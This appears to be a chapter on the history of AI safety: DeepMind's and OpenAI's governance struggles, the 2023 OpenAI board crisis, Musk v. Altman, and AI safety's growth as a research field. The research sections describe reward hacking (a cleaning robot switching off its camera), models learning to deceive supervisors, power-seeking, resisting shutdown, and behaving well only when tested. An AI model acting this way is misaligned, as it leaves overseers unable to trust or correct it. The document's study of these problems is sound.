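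In 2011 Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* quoted this remark alongside his prediction that human extinction would probably occur eventually, with technology playing a part. In the longer version of his answer, quoted in NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he qualified this prediction by saying that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He told TIME that he would talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that these conversations made her worry about her children's future.

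Not all of the early investors shared this concern. Hassabis first presented DeepMind in public in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI, mainly because he wanted to meet the conference's funder, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. At the previous year's summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive. According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, which is based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, Thiel provided £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million in funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Elon Musk invested about $8 million in 2013 and has said he did so to monitor progress in AI.

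### A board for a technology that did not exist

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It never disclosed the price, which reports put at $500 million to $650 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) first reported the unusual condition. Hassabis could have carried on without Google, since DeepMind had cash and a plan to pay for research by making games. But Google had far more money and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms meant to give DeepMind both while letting it keep control.

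Hodson reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which an Ethics Board would control the core technology if DeepMind ever created AGI. One source told Hodson the agreement had solid legal force, and another said all three founders sat on the board. The companies did not publish the members' names. Three years after the sale, the Guardian ran an article titled *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, and DeepMind later refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions.

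The contract may well have been as strong as Hodson's source believed, but it covered a hypothetical technology. No known term gave the board a say over what DeepMind was building at the time, and Google controlled the budget.

A meeting of DeepMind's safety board also helped to create a competitor. Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of AI by gathering the best developers in a single team, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him. In 2015 he invited Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to the board's meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Both men backed OpenAI soon afterwards. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he thought they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to double-cross him.

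### The bid for independence

DeepMind's founders evidently did not think the board was enough, because they spent years trying to gain more independence from Google. When Google reorganised under a holding company, Alphabet, in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate unit. Alphabet's executives refused, arguing that AI was too strategic to let go and that DeepMind's only customer was Google. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away anyway. They suggested a legal structure similar to a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in April 2021.

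DeepMind was in a weak position because it could not cover its own costs. Hodson reports that it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017 and lost £282 million. In the five years to 2024, it had revenue of more than $7.8 billion, all from within Alphabet, and used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses. Hassabis's bargaining power came mostly from his staff, many of whom felt more loyal to him than to Google and could easily have found work at Facebook or Apple.

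The talks had already failed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The release alarmed Google, which drew DeepMind closer still. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI laboratory in California, into what Google DeepMind calls a "single, focused team". Hassabis ran the combined laboratory, which gave him authority over many more people and computers, but he lost most of the distance from Google that he had wanted.

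In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and would report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three engineers told Nolan (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) that DeepMind was losing some independence and that power was shifting to California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

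A dispute over military work is better evidence than job titles. When DeepMind was sold, its leaders reportedly got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes. In February 2025 Google removed from its public principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and that a group in London started a union drive. Their reliance on a petition and a union suggests that they had no ethics board with the power to refuse.

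In terms of power, this is a fairly clear case of absorption. The effect on the field's purpose is less clear, because Google adopted DeepMind's ambition to build AGI, which was embarrassing in 2010 and which Pichai now writes about in memos to staff. DeepMind's founders also still talk about the danger. Legg co-authored a 145-page paper on preventing severe harm from AGI (Fortune, 2025). Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis as having a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" was much more important than the commercial race. He added that DeepMind was now only one of several competitors.

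### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In the email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, but the people working on it would be paid like the staff of a successful start-up.

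Musk was already worried about Google. He has described late-night arguments about AI safety with its co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital forms of life. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. In 2026 he testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which at the time had all the money, computers and talent (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

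One fear is that humans will lose control of an AI system, and another is that the wrong humans will control it. In their emails, the founders wrote much more about the second. That fear is reasonable, but people who have it are likely to feel reassured if they are in charge themselves.

OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders included Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, and Ilya Sutskever, who had gone to Google after helping to win the ImageNet contest. Altman had suggested that a foundation governed by five people should own the technology and decide how to use it "for the good of the world". He later proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that could endanger humanity. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.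 He contributed $38 million in the first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI fits Fligstein and McAdam's picture of a challenger only loosely. It had little money compared with Google, but few challengers have billionaires among their founders. Which event counts as the shock is also debatable. The obvious candidate is Google's purchase of DeepMind, which put an unusually large share of the field's talent inside one company. But Musk was already worried about AI, so the purchase probably strengthened an existing concern rather than creating it.

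### The 2017 dispute over control

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders doubted that a nonprofit could pay for their plans. Sutskever explained in an email that July that, until recently, nobody could use many graphics chips together to speed up one experiment. Google could run more experiments than a university, but each one took about as long. New methods had removed this limit, so whoever owned the most chips could now train much larger networks. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 chips.

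The founders discussed setting up a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control", although he said this would change quickly. Altman testified that Musk had originally asked for 90 per cent (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*).

On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though OpenAI was meant to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him. They also admitted they had let the idea of making money within two or three years drive their own decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that he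 had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay.

They kept the nonprofit for the time being, but they still needed money. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He favoured attaching it to his car company, Tesla, whose revenue could pay for the research. The others did not do this, and he left the board in February.

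### The Charter and the for-profit arm

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter stating that its primary duty was to humanity. In the most unusual clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, so it could easily avoid keeping the promise.

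Around 2019 an OpenAI executive proposed a similar arrangement to Hassabis over dinner, according to people familiar with the conversation. Under the proposal, if either laboratory got close to AGI, it would tell the other and the two would work together. Hassabis preferred to continue alone.

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, explaining that it had been unable to raise enough money as a nonprofit. The new company capped investors' returns, and first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

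These were real constraints on paper, although a cap of 100 times matters only to people who expect very large returns. They also did not reduce OpenAI's dependence on whoever supplied its computers. In 2016 Microsoft had offered $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI helped promote its products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. OpenAI was later less able to refuse terms. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion in total by 2023. During those years a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic.

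### Five days in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The others were Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

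On Saturday, investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so many of the staff stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. A senior executive told employees that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with OpenAI's financial or safety practices.

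Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Directors also approached Anthropic about a merger, but its chief executive declined. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, and alleged that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

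Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Microsoft soon obtained a non-voting seat.

The crisis was more complicated than a contest between safety and profit. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, for instance by not telling it about ChatGPT before its release, and had given inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. The directors had not accused him of building or releasing a dangerous system, but their complaint mattered for safety because directors cannot supervise a company if they cannot rely on what its chief executive tells them.

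On Friday the legal structure worked as its designers intended. The directors had no obligation to the investors and could dismiss the chief executive without asking them. By Monday this hardly mattered, because Microsoft had the computers and could hire the entire staff. If the staff had left, taking their knowledge with them, the nonprofit would have controlled very little.

Fligstein and McAdam's account fits these five days better than it fits the rest of OpenAI's history. The directors broke a convention by removing a popular chief executive without preparing his backers, both sides used tactics that would have been unthinkable a week earlier, and the old order returned with a few adjustments. The state, however, did not have to restore it. The directors might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had explained themselves properly on the first day, but probably no explanation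 would have satisfied the investors.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business. OpenAI was a charity incorporated in Delaware and operating in California, so the attorneys general of both states had authority to intervene. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

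OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the directors must consider only the mission when they deal with safety questions.

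OpenAI removed the caps on profit. The nonprofit would have received everything above the caps, so it gave up a great deal if OpenAI ever becomes as profitable as its founders expected. In return, the Foundation received shares that are already very valuable and kept the kind of formal control that the board had used in 2023. However, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to use that control against the company, they would have to overrule decisions they had helped make.

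The attorneys general probably did more to preserve the nonprofit's control than anyone inside OpenAI. In Fligstein and McAdam's terms, they were powerful outsiders who let the incumbents keep their position but imposed conditions.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk started a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted about $150 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a return to nonprofit status. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. They said Musk had known about the for-profit plans and sued because he had failed to get control.

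The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. Out of the jury's hearing, she remarked that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite those risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and expert witness for Musk, testified that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

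On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk complained that the judge had handed out a "free license to loot charities", and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Taha reports that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a factual question and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

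The exhibits are more useful than the verdict for understanding why the founders acted as they did. But they are incomplete, because each side chose emails that helped its case and some passages remain redacted.

### How sincere were the fears?

One possible explanation is that the founders meant what they said, but the cost of computing power changed their organisations. The timing supports this. DeepMind's founders sold the company to get money and computers, and OpenAI's founders began to discuss a for-profit company just as they realised how much computing power they would need. Musk told them in December 2018 that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". As the bills grew, each organisation's backer gained influence.

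The emails also contain good evidence for a less flattering reading, that from the start safety was partly a way to recruit people and attack a rival. In November 2015 Brockman wanted OpenAI's announcement to be about humanity winning rather than any particular company, and called this the best way to become a leading research institution. On launch day Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff, and that people were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The next day OpenAI also raised everyone's salary by $100,000. A few weeks later Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less of its science as AGI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

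The founders could have advertised these fears and still sincerely held them. What they were willing to give up is better evidence of their sincerity. Legg risked putting off good applicants by telling them about the danger, and Hassabis spent years on a campaign for independence that irritated his employer. The founders were much less willing to give up control. Musk would not accept a minority stake, Hassabis turned down an agreement to collaborate, and OpenAI has never used the clause in its Charter about helping a competitor.

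Musk's later career is also hard to explain by a shortage of capital. He was rich enough to fund a laboratory with any structure he liked, and he founded another company to compete in the race he had warned about. A shortage of capital is a more convincing explanation for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, because they tried the nonprofit route first and had no comparable fortune. But it does not explain why they fought so hard over who would be in charge.

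The founders defend themselves by arguing that somebody will build AGI, that whoever builds it will have the most influence over its safety, and that careful people should therefore be at the frontier. OpenAI's Charter states that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient without a leading position in the technology. This argument has some merit even if the founders' motives were mixed. Google was investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed, and researchers who can study the most capable models can find problems that outsiders would miss.

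The argument's weak point is its assumption that AGI is coming anyway, which Altman's 2015 email addresses in one sentence. Every group that joins the race for this reason makes the assumption more likely to be true. OpenAI's founding ended whatever chance there was of the single team Hassabis had envisioned, and xAI later became another competitor whose founder distrusted the existing ones. Each founder considered himself more careful than his rivals, so the argument justified each new laboratory and gave no one a reason to stop.

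The defence would be easier to accept if either laboratory had used its position to slow down when that meant a major sacrifice. Both have held back individual models for testing, but neither has given up its competitive position.

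## AI safety enters machine learning research

While OpenAI's founders were emailing each other about the dangers of superhuman AI, most academics thought the subject was "very fringe", as David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared the academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

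The field here is machine learning research. Neural network researchers had only recently become its incumbents, and the people who worried about superhuman AI were barely part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote mostly online, had founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else. Both wrote about agents far more intelligent than any existing program, so machine learning researchers had nothing to test.

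In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research on how to gain AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls. About 8,600 people had signed it by the middle of 2016, probably because signing didn't require believing in superintelligence. One of the institute's research grants supported Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, who co-wrote the paper that turned concerns about AI's risks into a list of machine learning problems.

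### Cleaning robots instead of superintelligence

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", in which a designer has one task in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence were unnecessary and often led to imprecise speculation. Their main example was an office cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

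- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking:** it gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask people about every object, so it has to learn from occasional answers which ones to throw away.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
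- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean offices and behaves dangerously in a factory.

These problems were closer to the philosophers' concerns than they looked. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller connect side effects to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive AI, and scalable oversight to the problem of supervising a superintelligence.

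The new wording let researchers propose solutions and find out what was wrong with them. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between the present state of the world, sₜ, and the starting state, s₀. But the robot would then try to stop every other source of change, including people going about their business. The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. That works better, but standing still is not always safe, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

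Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry about the future state of its surroundings. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives the agent only two options, so it adds just one bit of empowerment despite its large effect. An agent could also lower its empowerment by smashing a vase, which removes the option of breaking it later.

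"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave safety research a set of experiments that a graduate student could run and connected it to existing work on robustness and exploration. It also left a lot out. It supported work on privacy, fairness, security, economics and policy but treated these as separate subjects. It mentioned only in passing the problem of an agent that prevents people from shutting it down, which is central to the fear of losing control of AI. It described AI as likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial and did not discuss whether anyone should refrain from building it.

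Safety researchers took the incumbents' point of view and described the danger as a kind of engineering failure that the incumbents already wanted to avoid. Fligstein would call this social skill. Nobody broke a rule, and it is hard to find a shock to the field, unless the rapid progress of neural networks counts as one. The safety researchers were conforming and building a niche, as Fligstein and McAdam expect challengers to do in ordinary times.

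### What came back in 2021

Five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) offered a new list of research problems. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper. The new list covered making systems withstand attacks and rare events, monitoring them for hazards, aligning their goals with human values, and "systemic safety", which means protecting the surroundings in which people use them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this idea of safety is wider than the 2016 one because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

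Hendrycks and colleagues took up several of the fears set aside in 2016 and presented them in technical form. They discussed systems that help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and systems that seek power as a means to other goals. They also warned that a model might learn to deceive its supervisors simply because deception earned it more approval. As precedents, they cited Volkswagen cars designed to cheat emissions tests and simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when the experimenter checked on them. To address hidden behaviour of this kind, they proposed planting known flaws in models and testing whether detectors could find them.

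They also wrote about power and money, which the 2016 paper had barely discussed. They argued that competition may push companies to take shortcuts, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, and that the companies that set AI's goals may not serve the public. But their remedy was still mostly research, because companies would be under less pressure to take shortcuts if safety researchers could make safe systems cheaper to build. They called policy work integral to safety but left it to others, since they expected most of their readers to be engineers.

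### How large the field is

The number of people in AI safety depends heavily on who is included. By an unofficial count from September 2025, the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff did technical research at 68 active organisations, and about 490 more worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects at 45 organisations. Several organisations, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are in both groups. The total was about 400 in 2022. These are rough estimates based largely on the organisations' websites, and the technical list seems to include one organisation twice. It also leaves out academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

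Roytburg and Miller counted the safety and ethics papers among 102,329 papers, including archival workshop papers, from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers, or 6.3 per cent of the total. The annual number rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The 1,275 papers for 2025 exclude two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS (the renamed NIPS) and ICML, which had not yet published their official proceedings. The conferences also grew, so the share of papers on safety and ethics may not have risen.

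About 2,900 of the papers matched only safety terms, less than 3 per cent of all the conferences' papers. Yet 9,634 people had only papers of this kind in the sample, roughly fifteen times the number of full-time technical staff in the other count. Many of the 9,634 were probably students who contributed to a single paper, or specialists in older subjects such as robustness who would not call themselves AI safety researchers.

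The number of people who want to enter the field has grown much faster than the number of jobs. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Many such programmes depend on a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". By one tally of individually announced grants, governments overtook philanthropists as funders in about 2023. But the tally leaves out grants that donors report only in aggregate, so it probably understates what Coefficient Giving spends.

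Fligstein and McAdam expect a field that relies on one rich patron to be vulnerable. Government money makes AI safety less vulnerable in that way, though governments may want different research.

### The divide between safety and ethics

AI ethics is a neighbouring body of research on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring or policing. Its researchers tend to ask whose interests a system serves, while safety researchers more often ask whether anyone can control it. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, and safety researchers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

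To measure the divide, the two researchers built a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in their sample, linking co-authors. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations join two people on the same side. If people chose co-authors without regard to subject, the figure would be about 50 per cent. For safety researchers alone it is 73.5 per cent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 per cent.

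However, 51 per cent of the people in this network had published on both subjects. The three percentages agree exactly if the network contains only two kinds of author, which suggests that the calculation either left out the people who had published on both or assigned each of them to a single subject. If it left them out, the result describes only 2,236 specialists and excludes everyone who works across the divide.

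The evidence that a few people bridge the safety and ethics communities is weaker than it seems. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics, but they still lay on 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also call the connections extremely fragile, because the share falls to zero once the 100 best-connected people are removed, but the same happens in the shuffled networks. Both results mostly show that a few prolific people hold the whole network together, as in many sciences.

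A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels. The gap is real but modest. The categories also depend on the choice of keywords, although Roytburg and Miller had a graduate researcher from each area review the lists.

The two communities could define themselves as one. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition under which research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include work on biased hiring software. Despite the definition's appeal, the paper finds that safety researchers and organisations often talk in ways that conflict with it.

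Fligstein and McAdam argue that challengers are more likely to transform a field when virtually all of them unite. Safety and ethics researchers seem like natural allies because both think companies are releasing AI systems too carelessly, so the division between them probably makes transformation less likely. It also lets companies answer one group's complaints while ignoring the other's. But co-authorship is a poor measure of political alliance, since people can support the same law without writing a paper together. And neural network researchers took over machine learning without uniting its other minorities.

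The two sides are competing for position, but they also disagree about which harms matter most and how much weight to give to disasters that may never happen, so Goldstone and Useem's point about values applies here. A better slogan would not settle that disagreement. The public is another potential ally. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, another article in Transformer, argues that safety advocates raised the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal.

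### Why safety has no ImageNet

Neural networks won over computer vision researchers in 2012 by beating rival methods on a benchmark those researchers already accepted. AI safety has no similarly accepted measure, partly because the failures that worry people most are rare or have not happened yet. ImageNet's organisers could test a program on 100,000 photographs and count its mistakes, but safety researchers have no comparable sample of catastrophes. Testing can also change the behaviour being measured, since a capable model may behave well only because it has detected the test.

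Any score is also a proxy for what people want, and a developer who trains hard for the score may neglect that goal. People also disagree about what the goal is. There is also a commercial obstacle. AlexNet gave companies something they already wanted, and its rivals had to copy it or fall behind. A model that is safer but less useful doesn't create that pressure.

Koch and Peterson write that before benchmarks, AI researchers judged progress by peer review and theoretical agreement. Much of AI safety still works that way, and a good deal of the reviewing happens on internet forums. DARPA lost patience with this approach to judging AI research in the 1980s, and funders of AI safety may eventually do the same. But the early benchmarks worked because counting wrongly transcribed words was a reasonable measure of what DARPA wanted.

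In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the many existing safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Using principal component analysis, a standard technique, they found the single combination of scores along which the models varied most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation and gave each model one capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means identical rankings, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

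| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising very capable systems | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Supervising very capable systems | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
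| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Bias when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Harmful conduct in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Several safety benchmarks therefore measured capability at least as well as the tests designed for it. A company could train a larger model, watch these scores rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and say it can happen without intent to mislead.

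The benchmarks most closely correlated with capability mainly covered topics that AI safety researchers care about, while the bias benchmarks, which come from the ethics side, mostly measured something other than capability. Companies can also misuse bias tests. The BBQ test has an easier version that gives the model enough information to answer, which its designers included only for comparison. Scores on this version have a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

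How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as what they are measuring. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

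A benchmark can be useful even when the correlation is high. If bigger models do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, even though no safety research produced the improvement. The criticism of GPQA is also a little unfair. GPQA was meant to supply difficult questions for experiments in which people supervise a model that knows more than they do. Those experiments measure how much the supervision helps, not how many questions the model can answer alone. The largest model in the sample was also hundreds of times the size of the smallest. Such a wide range tends to produce strong correlations, and the 2024 results may not hold among today's leading models.

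NeurIPS published the study in its datasets and benchmarks track, which brought this criticism of safety research into the discipline's most prestigious venue. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. Roytburg and Miller cite the study and want tests that score resistance to misuse and fairness between groups together, which would also give the two communities a shared project. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" more broadly, for company leaders who warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the people who should build it. This accusation concerns the leaders' motives, which correlations between benchmarks cannot establish.

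### A close-knit community

*Contesting AI Safety*, an article in Tech Policy Press, draws on Ahmed and colleagues' account of the culture that produces much of this research. Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They find it at work in web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might encounter the ideas in a university reading group, get career advice from one organisation and a grant from another, and end up at an AI company while still reading the same forums. In their view, this is how a small group's moral convictions came to influence companies and governments. They argue that evaluating the group's claims requires understanding how it produces them.

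People in AI safety accept a good deal of this. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and partners, and warned that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

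Researchers who bypass conferences mainly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to chatbots. These are fair reasons to bypass conferences, but they don't explain why researchers so seldom look for critics outside their circle. If a researcher believes that disaster may be only a few years away, an unnoticed mistake is more serious than usual.

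*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship across 200 selected AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Each link between two co-authors of a paper with n authors was weighted by 1/√(n−1), so that long author lists would not dominate. More than 95 per cent of the authors were in a single connected network. People who had listed more than one affiliation made up under 10 per cent of all authors, but over 60 per cent of the quarter who most often linked others together. Many of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

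Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than elite universities, because their staff wrote more with one another. The students compare AI safety to a "trading zone", where companies, universities and nonprofits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent.

This evidence is interesting but fragile. The students built the sample by hand from landmark papers, forum posts and expert reading lists, so it reflects what insiders already consider important. The papers average at least nine authors, which makes it easy for nearly everyone to be connected. One reader noted that the MATS programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellows in such programmes may also list their university on work they did elsewhere, which would make universities look more central than they are.

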